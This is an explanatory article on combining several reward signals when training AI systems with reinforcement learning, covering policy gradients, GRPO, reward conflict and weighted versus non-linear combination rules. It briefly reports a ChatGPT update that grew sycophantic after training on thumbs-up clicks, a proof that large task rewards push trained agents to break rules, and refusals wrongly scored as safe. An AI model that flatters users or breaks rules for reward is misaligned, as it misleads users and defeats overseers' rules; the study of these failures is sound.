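# Conflicts between reward objectives in the training of AI systems

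## How two reward signals come to train one policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its behaviour. The system acts, a program or another model scores the result, and an optimiser adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used it to train walking robots and game-playing programs, and it is now a standard stage in making chatbots. The textbook version uses one score, but working versions often use several because people want an assistant that is correct, safe, reasonably brief and pleasant to read, and no single measurement covers all of that. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem of a faulty ChatGPT update, the company trains on reward signals from a variety of sources, and their relative weighting shapes the resulting behaviour. Signals in one training run can favour different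 behaviour, and the outcome then depends a good deal on the method used to combine them, which is an extension of the method for a single reward.

### Policy, reward and update

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest example. The state is the room temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. At the start, the policy is roughly random and the temperature swings. After many trials, the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

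Some invented numbers show what one step of training does. Say the room stands at 67°F, a spell of heating takes it to 69°F (reward 1), and a spell without heating lets it fall to 66°F (reward 0). Let the policy have a single adjustable parameter θ, with the probability of "on" equal to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 that probability is 0.5, so the expected reward is also 0.5. A rollout is one run of behaviour that then receives a score. A rollout with the heater on scores 0.5 more than expected, and a rollout with the heater off scores 0.5 less. This difference between the score and the expectation is the advantage, A. The policy-gradient update is

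Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is the step size, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) gives the direction in which to move θ to make that action more likely. In this example the gradient is 1 − p = 0.5 for "on" and −p = −0.5 for "off". With α = 1, an "on" rollout moves θ by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An "off" rollout moves it by (−0.5) × (−0.5), which is 0.25 again. Either way the probability of heating rises from 0.5 to about 0.56. The sign of the advantage determines whether the update reinforces or discourages the behaviour, and its size determines by how much. A large language model has billions of parameters in place of one θ, but the update has the same shape.

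A second signal could subtract a charge for electricity. If the charge is 0.3 per spell of heating, "on" nets 0.7 against 0 for "off", and training still favours heating. If it is 1.2, "on" nets −0.2, both advantages change sign, and the same update rule trains the heater to stay off.

For a language model, the prompt plays the part of the state and the whole response usually counts as one action, with one score at the end. There is a further difference. The thermostat starts from nothing, whereas a language model arrives at this stage with abilities worth keeping, and hard optimisation can wreck them: Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language and stray special characters among the symptoms. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, which is a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a frozen reference model, usually the same model as it stood before reinforcement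 learning. The objective becomes

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

for prompts x and responses y, where the KL term is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. A response that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was under the reference model contributes about 2.3, so at β = 0.1 it has to earn 0.23 of extra reward to pay for itself. Even a run with a single reward thus often has a second term pulling on the policy, although Lambert notes that many recent runs on mathematics and other reasoning tasks leave the penalty out.

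### Reward models and value functions

The thermostat's reward is a line of code. Nobody can write the line of code for "a helpful answer", so developers train a reward model instead. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people (or another AI model) which is better, and fit a network R so that the probability of preferring response w to response l is

σ( R(w) − R(l) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 2 points corresponds to an 88% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring response. Only the gap matters for the fit. Add 100 to every score and the predictions stay the same, so the zero of such a reward model is arbitrary, which becomes awkward once there is another score to combine it with. A cheaper substitute is a judge: an off-the-shelf language model with written instructions for grading. For mathematics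 or code, a program can often check the answer outright.

A value function, like a reward model, is a network that reads text and outputs a number, but it estimates how much future reward the current policy will collect from a given point, such as halfway through a response. Lambert sums up the reward model with the question "How good is this whole answer?" and the value function with "How much reward remains from here?" The reward model normally stays fixed during a run, while the value function has to keep changing because its targets come from recent rollouts of the policy, which is also changing.

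People call both the reward model and the value function critics, though strictly only the value function is one. One common recipe adds to the confusion by starting the two networks as near copies. OpenAI, for example, initialised the value function from the reward model when training InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model. The distinction matters when something goes wrong. In the update above, the expected reward of 0.5 served as a baseline, and a baseline that depends only on the state affects the noise in the update but not its average. A poor value function used this way makes training slow and noisy. In algorithms that use its predictions in place of future rewards, it can also push training in a wrong direction. A poor reward model is worse, because it trains the policy towards the wrong goal even when the optimiser works well.

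In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm most closely associated with early chatbot training, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the value function predicts the return at every token (a word or piece of a word). The advantage at a token is roughly the return that followed minus the prediction. PPO also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved past a set ratio in the desired direction, that token stops contributing to the update until the next batch.

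### Comparison within a group

A value function for a language model is typically another network about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well when the only score arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, the reward model scores them all, and the group's own average takes the place of the prediction. The advantage of response i is

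A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and every token in the response receives that same advantage. Take four responses to a mathematics problem, one of them right, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards teach the policy nothing from that prompt. The DeepSeek researchers used groups of 64. Their 7-billion-parameter model went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, after this stage.

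GRPO, now very common, has no value function, but the word "critic" is still in use. *CriticSearch* (2025) trains search agents with GRPO and calls its judging component a "retrospective critic".

GRPO also moved the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. The PPO recipe subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, so it enters the advantage calculation. GRPO adds it directly to the loss, which the optimiser minimises, so the advantages reflect only the reward. *DeepSeekMath* explains that this avoids complicating the advantage calculation. Even with a single reward, then, developers were already choosing where to combine it with the KL penalty.

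### Where a second signal comes from

Some second signals come from simple programs. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools using two rewards. The format reward was 0 or 1, for putting the required parts in the required order. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, a range six times as wide, for matching the right tool and its parameters. In their mathematics task, the second reward was for staying under a length limit. Their coding task had three rewards, for passing the tests, staying short and avoiding bugs.

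Other signals come from people. The ChatGPT update described in OpenAI's post-mortem, which was released in April 2025 and withdrawn within days, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Signals also come from reward models for style and general preference. The last stage of training DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, used preference reward models alongside checkable rewards on reasoning problems. Two signals can therefore train the same policy without scoring the same responses. One can apply to mathematics prompts and the other to everything else, and both still update the same parameters.

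Safety is the source with the longest literature. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while response B gives a full, well-organized answer. B ranks higher for helpfulness and A for harmlessness. An annotator who has to give one overall verdict must weigh the two criteria, and the training data don't record how. Dai and colleagues instead collected a separate ranking for each criterion, plus a label of safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. From these they trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, whose score becomes a safety reward when its sign is flipped. The safety labels give the cost model a meaningful zero, which an ordinary reward model lacks. Scores above zero mean harmful and scores below it mean harmless.

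It is less certain how separate the two signals are. The team found in early consultations that crowdworkers could have trouble separating helpfulness from harmlessness, and wrote guides to help them. Some judgements about harm may well have influenced the helpfulness rankings.

How much the two signals conflict also depends on how helpfulness is defined. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the same response receives separate scores from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness score gives credit for an informative refusal that offers safe alternatives. Under that definition, response A might score quite well on both, and much of the opposition between the two signals disappears before any algorithm has to handle it.

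### Places to join two signals

A developer who has a helpfulness score and a safety score for each response has to produce one updated policy. The developer can combine the two scores at five main points.

1. At the rewards. The developer turns the scores into one number per rollout and trains on that number as if it were the only reward. A weighted sum is the usual way. Yuan and colleagues multiply instead, so that a safety score of zero cancels any amount of helpfulness. Liu and colleagues also test a conditional form, which pays out the easier reward only if the harder one has passed a threshold.

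2. At the advantages. Each reward keeps its own baseline and normalisation, and the sum comes afterwards. This is the change that Liu and colleagues make to GRPO.

3. At the gradients. Each signal has its own loss and so its own preferred direction for the parameters, and a rule combines the directions into one step. Dai and colleagues estimate separate advantages for reward and cost, form two losses and take a single step on their combination, with a weight on the cost that training itself adjusts.

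4. At the action values. An action value is the future reward to expect from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. An agent can keep one critic per objective and pick its action by some combination of their estimates. This is more a matter for robots and games than for chatbots.

5. At finished models. Developers train one specialist per objective and then average the weights, or train a single student to match the specialists on text that the student itself writes. Lambert reports that Kimi K3 combined nine specialists by the latter method, and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. Signals can even meet after all training has ended: *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

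In an idealised setting with fixed weights, summing the two signals as rewards, advantages or gradients would give the same step, because the basic update is linear in the advantage and the advantage is linear in the reward. Practical algorithms add non-linear operations, such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation and PPO's clipping, so the step depends on whether the signals are summed before or after these operations.

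Suppose the group in the serial-killer example contains only two responses. The refusal, A, scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while the full answer, B, scores 0.9 and 0. Adding the rewards first gives 1.2 for A and 0.9 for B, which GRPO normalises to advantages of +1 and −1, so training moves towards refusal. Doubling the weight on helpfulness changes the totals to 1.4 and 1.8, and training moves equally strongly towards the full answer. If each reward is instead normalised separately, with equal weights, helpfulness gives A −1 and B +1, while safety gives A +1 and B −1. Both sums are zero, so the rewards produce no update. Exact cancellation is a feature of very small groups. With more responses, the results of the two orders of calculation usually differ only in degree.

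## What it means for two objectives to conflict

In the two-response example, each response received opposite advantages for helpfulness and safety, and the sums came to zero. It is natural to call that a conflict. But the policy might also have been able to write a third response that scored well on both, in which case it had nothing to give up. Researchers use the word "conflict" for at least five different situations:

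1. Trade-off. The best policy for one reward is not the best policy for the other. This is the textbook meaning: *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) speaks of conflicting objectives when it is impossible to minimise all of them at once.

2. Gradient conflict. At the current policy, the small change in parameters that most improves one reward makes the other worse. In symbols, g₁ · g₂ < 0, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two expected rewards.

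3. Rollout conflict. A single response gets a positive advantage from one reward and a negative advantage from the other. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, use this definition and treat an advantage of exactly zero as neutral.

4. Contradiction. The two rewards make incompatible demands on the same behaviour, so no policy can meet the standard that each of them sets.

5. Mismeasurement. The developer intends the two rewards to be compatible, but one of them measures the wrong thing. This is a cause rather than a pattern, and it can produce any of the other four.

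### Examples that separate them

Suppose an answer is x hundred words long. Let the reward for completeness be −(x − 2)², which is highest at 200 words, and the reward for brevity be −x², which is highest at zero. No length maximises both rewards, so there is a trade-off. At 500 words the gradients are −6 and −10, so shortening the answer raises both rewards. The gradients conflict only below 200 words, where shortening the answer raises one reward and lowers the other. At 100 words, for instance, they are +2 and −2. *Using Artificial Intelligence Models in System Identification* (2013) presents a classic problem of this kind and calls the two regions "harmony" and "conflict".

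Gradient conflict can also occur without a trade-off. Suppose a camera is on a sliding mount, where a is the mount's distance from its mark and b is the camera's own offset, so the picture is off-centre by a + b. One reward is −a² and the other is −(a + b)². Both are highest when a and b are zero. If training starts at a = 1 and b = −2, the gradients with respect to (a, b) are (−2, 0) and (2, 2), and their inner product is −4. Sliding the mount towards its mark then moves the picture further off-centre unless b changes too.

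Rollouts can conflict even when a single policy could maximize both rewards. Suppose four responses to a mathematics problem score (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) for correctness and brevity. Both rewards average 0.5, so each of the two middle responses has a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on the other. Half the rollouts therefore conflict, although a policy that always wrote the first response would get a perfect score on both. If the policy has one parameter per response and starts with equal probabilities, the gradients of the two rewards are at right angles, so they do not conflict.

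Whether two rewards contradict each other depends on what counts as good enough. Suppose an acceptable answer needs at least 100 words. A 150-word limit is compatible with that requirement, but a 50-word limit makes an acceptable answer impossible. In the extreme case, one reward is higher when the answer includes a warning and the other is higher when it leaves the warning out. *On the Problem Characteristics of Multi-objective Pseudo-Boolean Functions in Runtime Analysis* (2025) calls objectives "completely conflicting" when every improvement on one worsens the other. Every solution is then on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without a loss on another. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) covers the cases between full agreement and full conflict. Its test problem consists of n yes-or-no choices, and the two objectives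 agree on all but k of them. With n = 10 and k = 3, the two scores can total at most 17 out of 20. Many practical pairs of rewards probably also agree on a good deal and contradict each other on a few points.

Mismeasurement is harder to illustrate cleanly because it looks like one of the others until somebody checks the scores. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained language models on pairs of objectives, including helpfulness and truthfulness as scored by GPT-4 in the UltraFeedback dataset. These two objectives favoured different responses in only 19% of response pairs. Yet the trained models scored lower on truthfulness than the starting model, whatever weight the objectives had, which looked like a severe trade-off. But the models trained on UltraFeedback had also started to write long, repetitive text, up to about 970 words per response. Suppressing repetition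 during generation raised the scores on both objectives by 0.10 to 0.15. Repetitive text really is worse, so this isn't a pure case of mismeasurement, but much of the apparent conflict had little to do with truthfulness.

### Length limits and refusals

Limiting the length of a rambling model's responses may not reduce its accuracy. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across five benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 66.7% while the average response shrank from 3,165 tokens to 2,554. The starting model evidently used more tokens than it needed, so it could improve on both objectives. A correct response of 5,000 tokens could still have been a rollout conflict, with a positive advantage for correctness and a negative one for length. Training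 the same model on the same rewards with GRPO cut the average response to 1,568 tokens, and accuracy fell to 60.7%. The two methods differ in more than how far they shorten responses, but the drop suggests that the second model had begun to leave out useful work.

The limit lowers accuracy much more on problems that need long work. If every correct solution the model can produce for a problem takes 5,000 tokens, the model cannot both stay within a 4,000-token limit and earn the correctness reward. In one evaluation that Fang and colleagues report, the starting model's accuracy on AIME-24, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, was 18% with responses cut off at 2,048 tokens, 33% at 4,096 and 58% at 8,192. These figures overstate the trade-off because the model had not adapted its responses to the shorter limits. Training for brevity recovers some of the lost accuracy. At 2,048 tokens,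 the GRPO model averaged 51.1% across the five benchmarks, against 43.8% for the starting model.

The same two objectives can be compatible on one prompt and contradictory on another. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) makes this point about helpfulness and honesty, and reports results on a subset of examples where the two preferences disagree. Standard preference training with a single output head reduced the helpfulness score from 0.58 to 0.34 and the honesty score from 0.30 to 0.07. A version with a separate head for each objective raised both scores above their starting values, to 0.61 and 0.35, even though the preferences disagreed on every example.

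Whether a safe but useless refusal reflects a conflict between objectives depends on what else the policy could have written. If a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program, a plain answer is as safe as a refusal and more useful, so there is no trade-off. If the safety model scores the refusal higher because of the word "kill", the problem is a measurement error. But if the user asks for working instructions for a bomb, and the helpfulness reward gives credit only for the instructions, the two rewards do conflict. A definition of helpfulness like OpenAI's for GPT-5 reduces this conflict, but a bare refusal scores poorly for helpfulness under either definition.

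Results for helpfulness and harmlessness are similarly mixed. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) found only a mild trade-off when it varied the strength of each. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on one objective or both. The harmlessness model beat the helpfulness model on several tests of helpfulness, all of which penalise superficially helpful but misleading answers. Yet the model trained on both objectives often did worse than the models trained on just one.

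### A study of image generation

*From Competition to Synergy* (Huang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) attributes a failure in training an image generator to rollout conflict. The generator receives a picture of a subject, such as a particular cat, and a prompt, such as "A cat in a police outfit". It has to follow the prompt while keeping the cat recognisable. One reward measures the subject's similarity to the reference picture. The other comes from HPS-v3, a model trained on human preferences, which scores how well the image matches the prompt.

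An identity reward that compared whole pictures would penalize any change of background, even one the prompt had asked for. The team therefore isolated the subject before comparing pictures. On 200 images rated by people, the rank correlation between the identity reward and the human ratings was 0.75 with this step and 0.65 without it.

Huang and colleagues trained with GRPO on groups of 12 images per prompt, normalised each reward separately and added the advantages. With equal weights, the identity score rose from 0.760 to 0.861, but the prompt score fell from 7.87 to 4.12. Raising the weight on the prompt reward to 1.5 gave an identity score of 0.801 and a prompt score of 7.56, which was still below its starting point. They call this "competitive degradation". They examined 300 groups of 12 images, found opposing advantages in 50.2% of the samples, and attribute the degradation to these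 advantages cancelling. An image with one serious flaw then gets a weak or even slightly positive signal, although a person would reject it.

Their remedy has two parts. The first adds an extra term to the weighted sum of advantages:

0.5 · tanh(A_identity × A_prompt)

The tanh function keeps the product of the two advantages between −1 and 1. With weights of 0.5, advantages of +1 and −0.8 would normally sum to 0.1. The extra term is about −0.33, which brings the total to −0.23, so training discourages the image. An image with +1 on both gets 1.38 instead of 1. When both advantages are negative, their product is positive, so the method subtracts the term to avoid reducing the penalty. The second part of the method changes the weights as the generator turns noise into an image. The layout forms early and the fine detail later, so the prompt reward's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.3 while the identity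 reward's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

The full method reached 0.812 for identity and 8.32 for the prompt, both above the starting model. So a policy better at both existed, and an unavoidable trade-off did not cause the collapse under equal weights. Some trade-off may remain at higher scores, since the full method never matched the 0.861 for identity.

It is less clear that rollout conflict caused the collapse. With the varying weights alone, the scores were 0.795 and 7.95. With the extra term alone, at fixed equal weights, they were 0.811 and 7.23. Either change undid most of the damage, and the varying weights do not treat conflicting images differently from others. Equal weights may have weighted identity too heavily. The prompt score also comes from the same model that supplied the reward. On CLIP-T, a separate measure of the match between image and text, the full method scored 0.301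 against 0.304 for the starting model. But human judges preferred the full method's images for following the prompt, by 50% to 22% with the rest tied, so the improvement was probably real.

### How often signals oppose, and how often they would by chance

The figure of 50.2% sounds high, but two unrelated rewards would produce about the same. If each response has an even chance of being above or below average on each reward, and the two are independent, the signs differ half the time. More generally, if the two rewards follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the expected share of rollouts with opposing signs is

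arccos(ρ) / π

This gives 50% at ρ = 0, 33% at ρ = 0.5 and 67% at ρ = −0.5. A share of 50.2% corresponds to a correlation of about −0.01. The count in the image study is therefore what we would expect if keeping the cat recognisable and following the prompt were unrelated.

Even rewards for similar qualities often disagree. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) reports correlations of 0.41 to 0.46 between three automatic scores of image quality. If the same correlations held within a group, any two of these scores would fall on opposite sides of their group averages for about 35% of images. Some of that disagreement would be noise, since two of the scores, CLIP Score and HPS Score, each had a correlation of only about 0.1 with human preference labels.

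The number of conflicts also depends on the number of rewards. Three independent rewards fail to agree in sign 75% of the time, so adding a reward tends to raise the count whether or not it makes the task harder. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted conflicts over 200 training steps in a tool-calling task, with 512 prompts per step and four responses per prompt. It found 35,937 conflicting responses (about 9% of the total) with two rewards and 58,689 (about 14%) with three.

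| Source | Objectives | Unit counted | Share opposing | Share if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | subject identity, prompt | images | 50.2% | about 50% |
| Xu and colleagues | correct tool call, length | responses | 9% | about 50%, fewer with ties |
| Xu and colleagues | the same two and format | responses | 14% | about 75%, fewer with ties |
| Tsoi and Dönmez | helpfulness, correctness | pairs of responses | 3% | about 50% |
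| Tsoi and Dönmez | helpfulness, conciseness | pairs of responses | 77% | about 50% |

The low shares for tool calling do not show that those rewards agree. The length reward, which in this task is higher for longer reasoning, stops rising at 512 words, and the format reward is all or nothing. Many responses in a group therefore tie, and a tie gives an advantage of zero, which counts as neutral.

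The 77% disagreement rate between conciseness and helpfulness is more informative because it is well above chance. Tsoi and Dönmez obtained it by reversing the sign of a reward for verbosity, which disagreed with helpfulness on 23% of the same pairs. In training, low weights on helpfulness favoured concise answers and high weights favoured helpful ones, and no weight in the main experiment improved both.

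Whether a response is labelled as conflicting also depends on the other responses it is compared with. Xu and colleagues held responses fixed and enlarged the comparison group from four to 64. The label changed for 16% of responses with two rewards and for 27% with three. Of the responses flagged as conflicting in the two-reward run, 23% contained exactly the right tool calls. Such a response may be flagged only because its reasoning was shorter than that of others in its group.

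In *GD2PO*, Liu and colleagues tested whether conflicting rollouts are worse for training. They ranked each prompt's rollouts by how much of the advantage remained after summing across objectives. For example, advantages of +1 and −0.8 sum to 0.2, compared with 1.8 if both had the same sign. They then trained one model on the less conflicted half and another on the more conflicted half. The first model reached 61.8% accuracy at calling tools, and the second reached 60.7%. Training on all the rollouts gave 61.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points over five runs, so the difference between the halves could easily be chance.

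The same team found that rollout conflict between helpfulness and safety persisted throughout training. Fang and colleagues, however, used prompts from the same dataset and reward models from the same developer, and found that the gradients for the two objectives mostly agreed. The starting models differed, but both findings could hold even for the same model, because a gradient averages over many rollouts, and those on which the rewards agree can outweigh the rest.

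Whether there is a trade-off depends on the best policies that training can reach, so neither measurement settles it. *LLM-Based Evaluation Planning for Heterogeneous Optimization* (2026) judges conflict by the shape of the Pareto front, on the grounds that correlations and differences in ranking often miss conflicts. For a language model, tracing even a rough front means training with several weightings of the objectives and comparing the results.

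## Adding rewards with fixed weights

The usual way to train with several weightings is to multiply each reward by a fixed number and add the results. This is linear scalarisation. Call one complete run of behaviour an episode, and let V₁(π) and V₂(π) be the average total rewards that policy π collects per episode on two objectives. Training then maximises

w · V₁(π) + (1 − w) · V₂(π)

where w lies between 0 and 1. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of a mine that yields several minerals. If the weights are the market prices per kilo, the weighted sum is the value of everything mined, and it is hard to think of a better way to combine the quantities. The sum is also convenient. A weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums, so a developer can add the rewards at every step and hand the result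 to any algorithm built for a single reward.

With positive weights, any policy that maximizes the weighted sum of the rewards lies on the Pareto front. If it didn't, some other policy would be at least as good on both objectives and better on one, and would therefore have a higher weighted sum.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the policy with the highest combined score is on the Pareto front, provided that a gain on one objective with no loss on the other always raises that score. A weight of zero on the second objective breaks this condition, because (1, 0.9) and (1, 0) then get the same combined score. However, a policy can be on the front without being the best one for any choice of weights.

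### Three policies

Suppose training can produce exactly three policies, with these average scores:

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.4, 0.4)

All three policies are on the Pareto front, since none is at least as good as another on both objectives. The weighted sums for A, B and C are w, 1 − w and 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weights select C. When w falls below 0.5, the best policy changes from A to B, so a developer who finds A too one-sided and lowers w from 0.51 to 0.49 gets a policy that is just as one-sided in favor of the other objective.

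C loses because its scores are only moderately good. If it scored (0.6, 0.6), it would win for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. But somebody might reasonably want C even with its current scores. In the mining example, Roijers and colleagues imagine an owner who prefers a site with less of each mineral because it at least partly satisfies clients with different interests. Policies like C lie in a dent in the front, called a concave region, and the standard objection to weighted sums is that no choice of weights selects these policies.

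### Tossing a coin between A and B

The developer could also toss a coin before each episode and run A on heads and B on tails. The average score would be (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both objectives. Changing the coin's bias gives any other point on the line from A to B. More generally, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that when policies can randomise, the achievable average returns form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. C is then no longer on the Pareto front, so it is correct that the weighted sum never selects it.

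Each episode of the coin policy is still one-sided. Whether the coin is better than C depends on whether utility is calculated from the average score or calculated for each episode and then averaged. Suppose utility is the product of the two scores. The coin's average score is (0.5, 0.5), so the utility of the average is 0.25, compared with 0.16 for C. But each episode of the coin policy scores either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so its average utility is zero, while C's is still 0.16. Researchers call the first criterion "scalarised expected returns" and the second "expected scalarised returns". *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) explains that the two coincide when utility is linear and can favour different policies when it is not.

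Roijers and colleagues recommend optimizing the utility of the average outcome when one user runs the policy many times and the results accumulate, and the average utility of the outcomes when each episode serves a different user. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates the difference with a commuter, who can accept a route that is good on average but occasionally slow, and a patient, who cares about their own cure and side effects rather than the average over all patients. A chatbot's user is usually closer to the patient, because an overly cautious answer to someone else doesn't help a user who receives a reckless one.

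So the concave-front objection fails if only averages matter and the policy may randomise. It holds if the developer rules out randomising, which Roijers and colleagues think may be appropriate for clinical treatment, or if a non-linear utility applies to each episode separately. Robots can often get round the objection without randomising. If a single episode contains many choices between A, B and C, the policy can alternate between A and B. When each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, alternating beats always choosing C on both objectives if γ exceeds two thirds.

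Randomising leaves one difficulty in place. At w = 0.5 every mixture of A and B has the same weighted sum, and at any other weight one of the two extremes wins, so no weight picks out the even mixture in particular. A KL penalty removes this difficulty. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, show that with the penalty included in the objectives, some weight reaches every point on the front and the best policy changes continuously as the weight changes. Suppose a language model chooses between three responses that score as A, B and C do, the reference model gives them equal probabilities, and β = 0.1. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

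e^(weighted score / β)

At w = 0.5, the probabilities are 42% for A, 42% for B and 16% for C. At w = 0.6, A has 79%. Between w = 0.9 and w = 1, A rises only from 99.3% to 99.7%. Jiang and colleagues note more generally that evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced trade-offs, so they choose the weights by distance along the front. A weaker penalty brings the jump back. At β = 0.01, moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 raises A from 12% to 88%. C is never the most likely response, whatever the weight or the strength of the penalty.

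### Nominal and effective weights

So far both objectives have used the same scale. Suppose instead that the second reward runs from 0 to 10, so that B = (0, 10) and C = (0.4, 4). The policies behave as before, but the switch between A and B now comes at w = 10/11, or about 0.91. A developer who sets w = 0.5 to weight the two objectives equally has in effect given the second ten times the weight of the first. This mistake is easy to make with reward models, because their scores have no natural unit.

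Rescaling both rewards to run from 0 to 1 may not give them equal influence, because each reward's influence depends on how much its scores vary among the responses the policy writes. If almost every response scores between 0.96 and 1 for safety, while helpfulness varies between 0.3 and 0.8, an equally weighted sum ranks the responses mostly by helpfulness. The spread of scores also changes during training, so a reward's effective weight changes even though its nominal weight is fixed.

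*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents, which look up documents before answering, on the quality of the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in retrieval. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so the bonus is at most 0.25 and a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. The bonus can still change the order of partly correct answers. For example, an answer worth 0.4 with perfect retrieval gets 0.65 and beats an answer worth 0.6 with a retrieval score of 0. Before training with the combined reward, the researchers applied several coefficients to 3,840 saved rollouts and counted how often the bonus reversed the ranking of two rollouts or the sign of an advantage. Other projects could copy this check, which takes little compute.

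The coefficient can also have no effect. If every rollout in a group has the same answer score, only the bonus distinguishes them. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, and both contain the factor 0.25, so it cancels. In those groups a coefficient of 0.25 gives the same advantages as a coefficient of 25. This may be useful, since the group would otherwise provide no training signal, but the bonus's influence then does not reflect its nominal weight.

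Poor results from a weighted sum are therefore hard to interpret. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews with rewards for sentiment and length. Over eight trials, the fixed weighted sum balanced the two poorly. They blame the fixed sum itself and may be right, but a mismatch between the rewards' scales could produce similar results. In some experiments, changing the weights has barely changed behaviour. Some developers instead let the weights adjust during training, which can make the policy swing between objectives.

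With fixed weights, a large enough task reward can also outweigh the penalty for breaking a rule. If the penalty is 5 points, a policy will follow the rule when breaking it earns 4 points but break it when doing so earns 6. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves a version of this in a model where an agent chooses between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. As long as the task has any positive weight, raising its value eventually pushes the probability of the task action towards 1, even in situations where people never reward that action. Capping the task reward at 1 point solves part of the problem, because an action that is certain to break the rule then always loses more than it earns. But a shortcut that earns an extra 0.5 points and has a 4% chance of causing a violation carries an average penalty of only 0.2 points, so training still favours it.

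### Rules other than a sum

Several non-linear rules do favour C. The table applies four rules to the three policies and the fair coin. The last rule uses a pass mark of 0.3 on each objective.

| Rule | A | B | C | Coin: utility of the average | Coin: average of the utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 |
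| Number of pass marks reached | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Taking the minimum scores a policy by its worst objective. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a special case in which the "objectives" are the same task under different assumptions about how the world works, and maximizing the minimum gives the best guarantee across all of them. However, improving the better objective doesn't raise the minimum. A policy that scores (0.4, 0.9) ties with one that scores (0.4, 0.4), so the two-line proof no longer applies and training may return a policy that another one beats. Roijers and colleagues describe a standard fix, the Tchebycheff rule, which scores a policy mainly by its largest shortfall from an ideal score and adds a small multiple of all the shortfalls to break ties.

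The product behaves like a sum whose weights change with the scores. A small gain in one score raises the product by that gain times the other score, so at (0.9, 0.1) an extra 0.1 on the second objective adds 0.09 and an extra 0.1 on the first adds only 0.01. The product also has the practical advantage that measuring one reward on a scale ten times as large doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every product by ten. But adding a constant to one reward can change the ranking, which it wouldn't do with a sum. A product therefore needs rewards with a meaningful zero, and an ordinary reward model fitted to preferences doesn't have one.

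A developer can also use a threshold as a requirement, for example by choosing the policy with the highest first score among those that score at least 0.3 on the second. A doesn't qualify, and C has a first score of 0.4 while B has 0, so the developer chooses C. If the threshold is 0.5, only B qualifies. If the threshold applies to average scores and the policy may randomise, C is not the best choice even at 0.3, because running A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time gives an average of 0.7 on the first score and 0.3 on the second.

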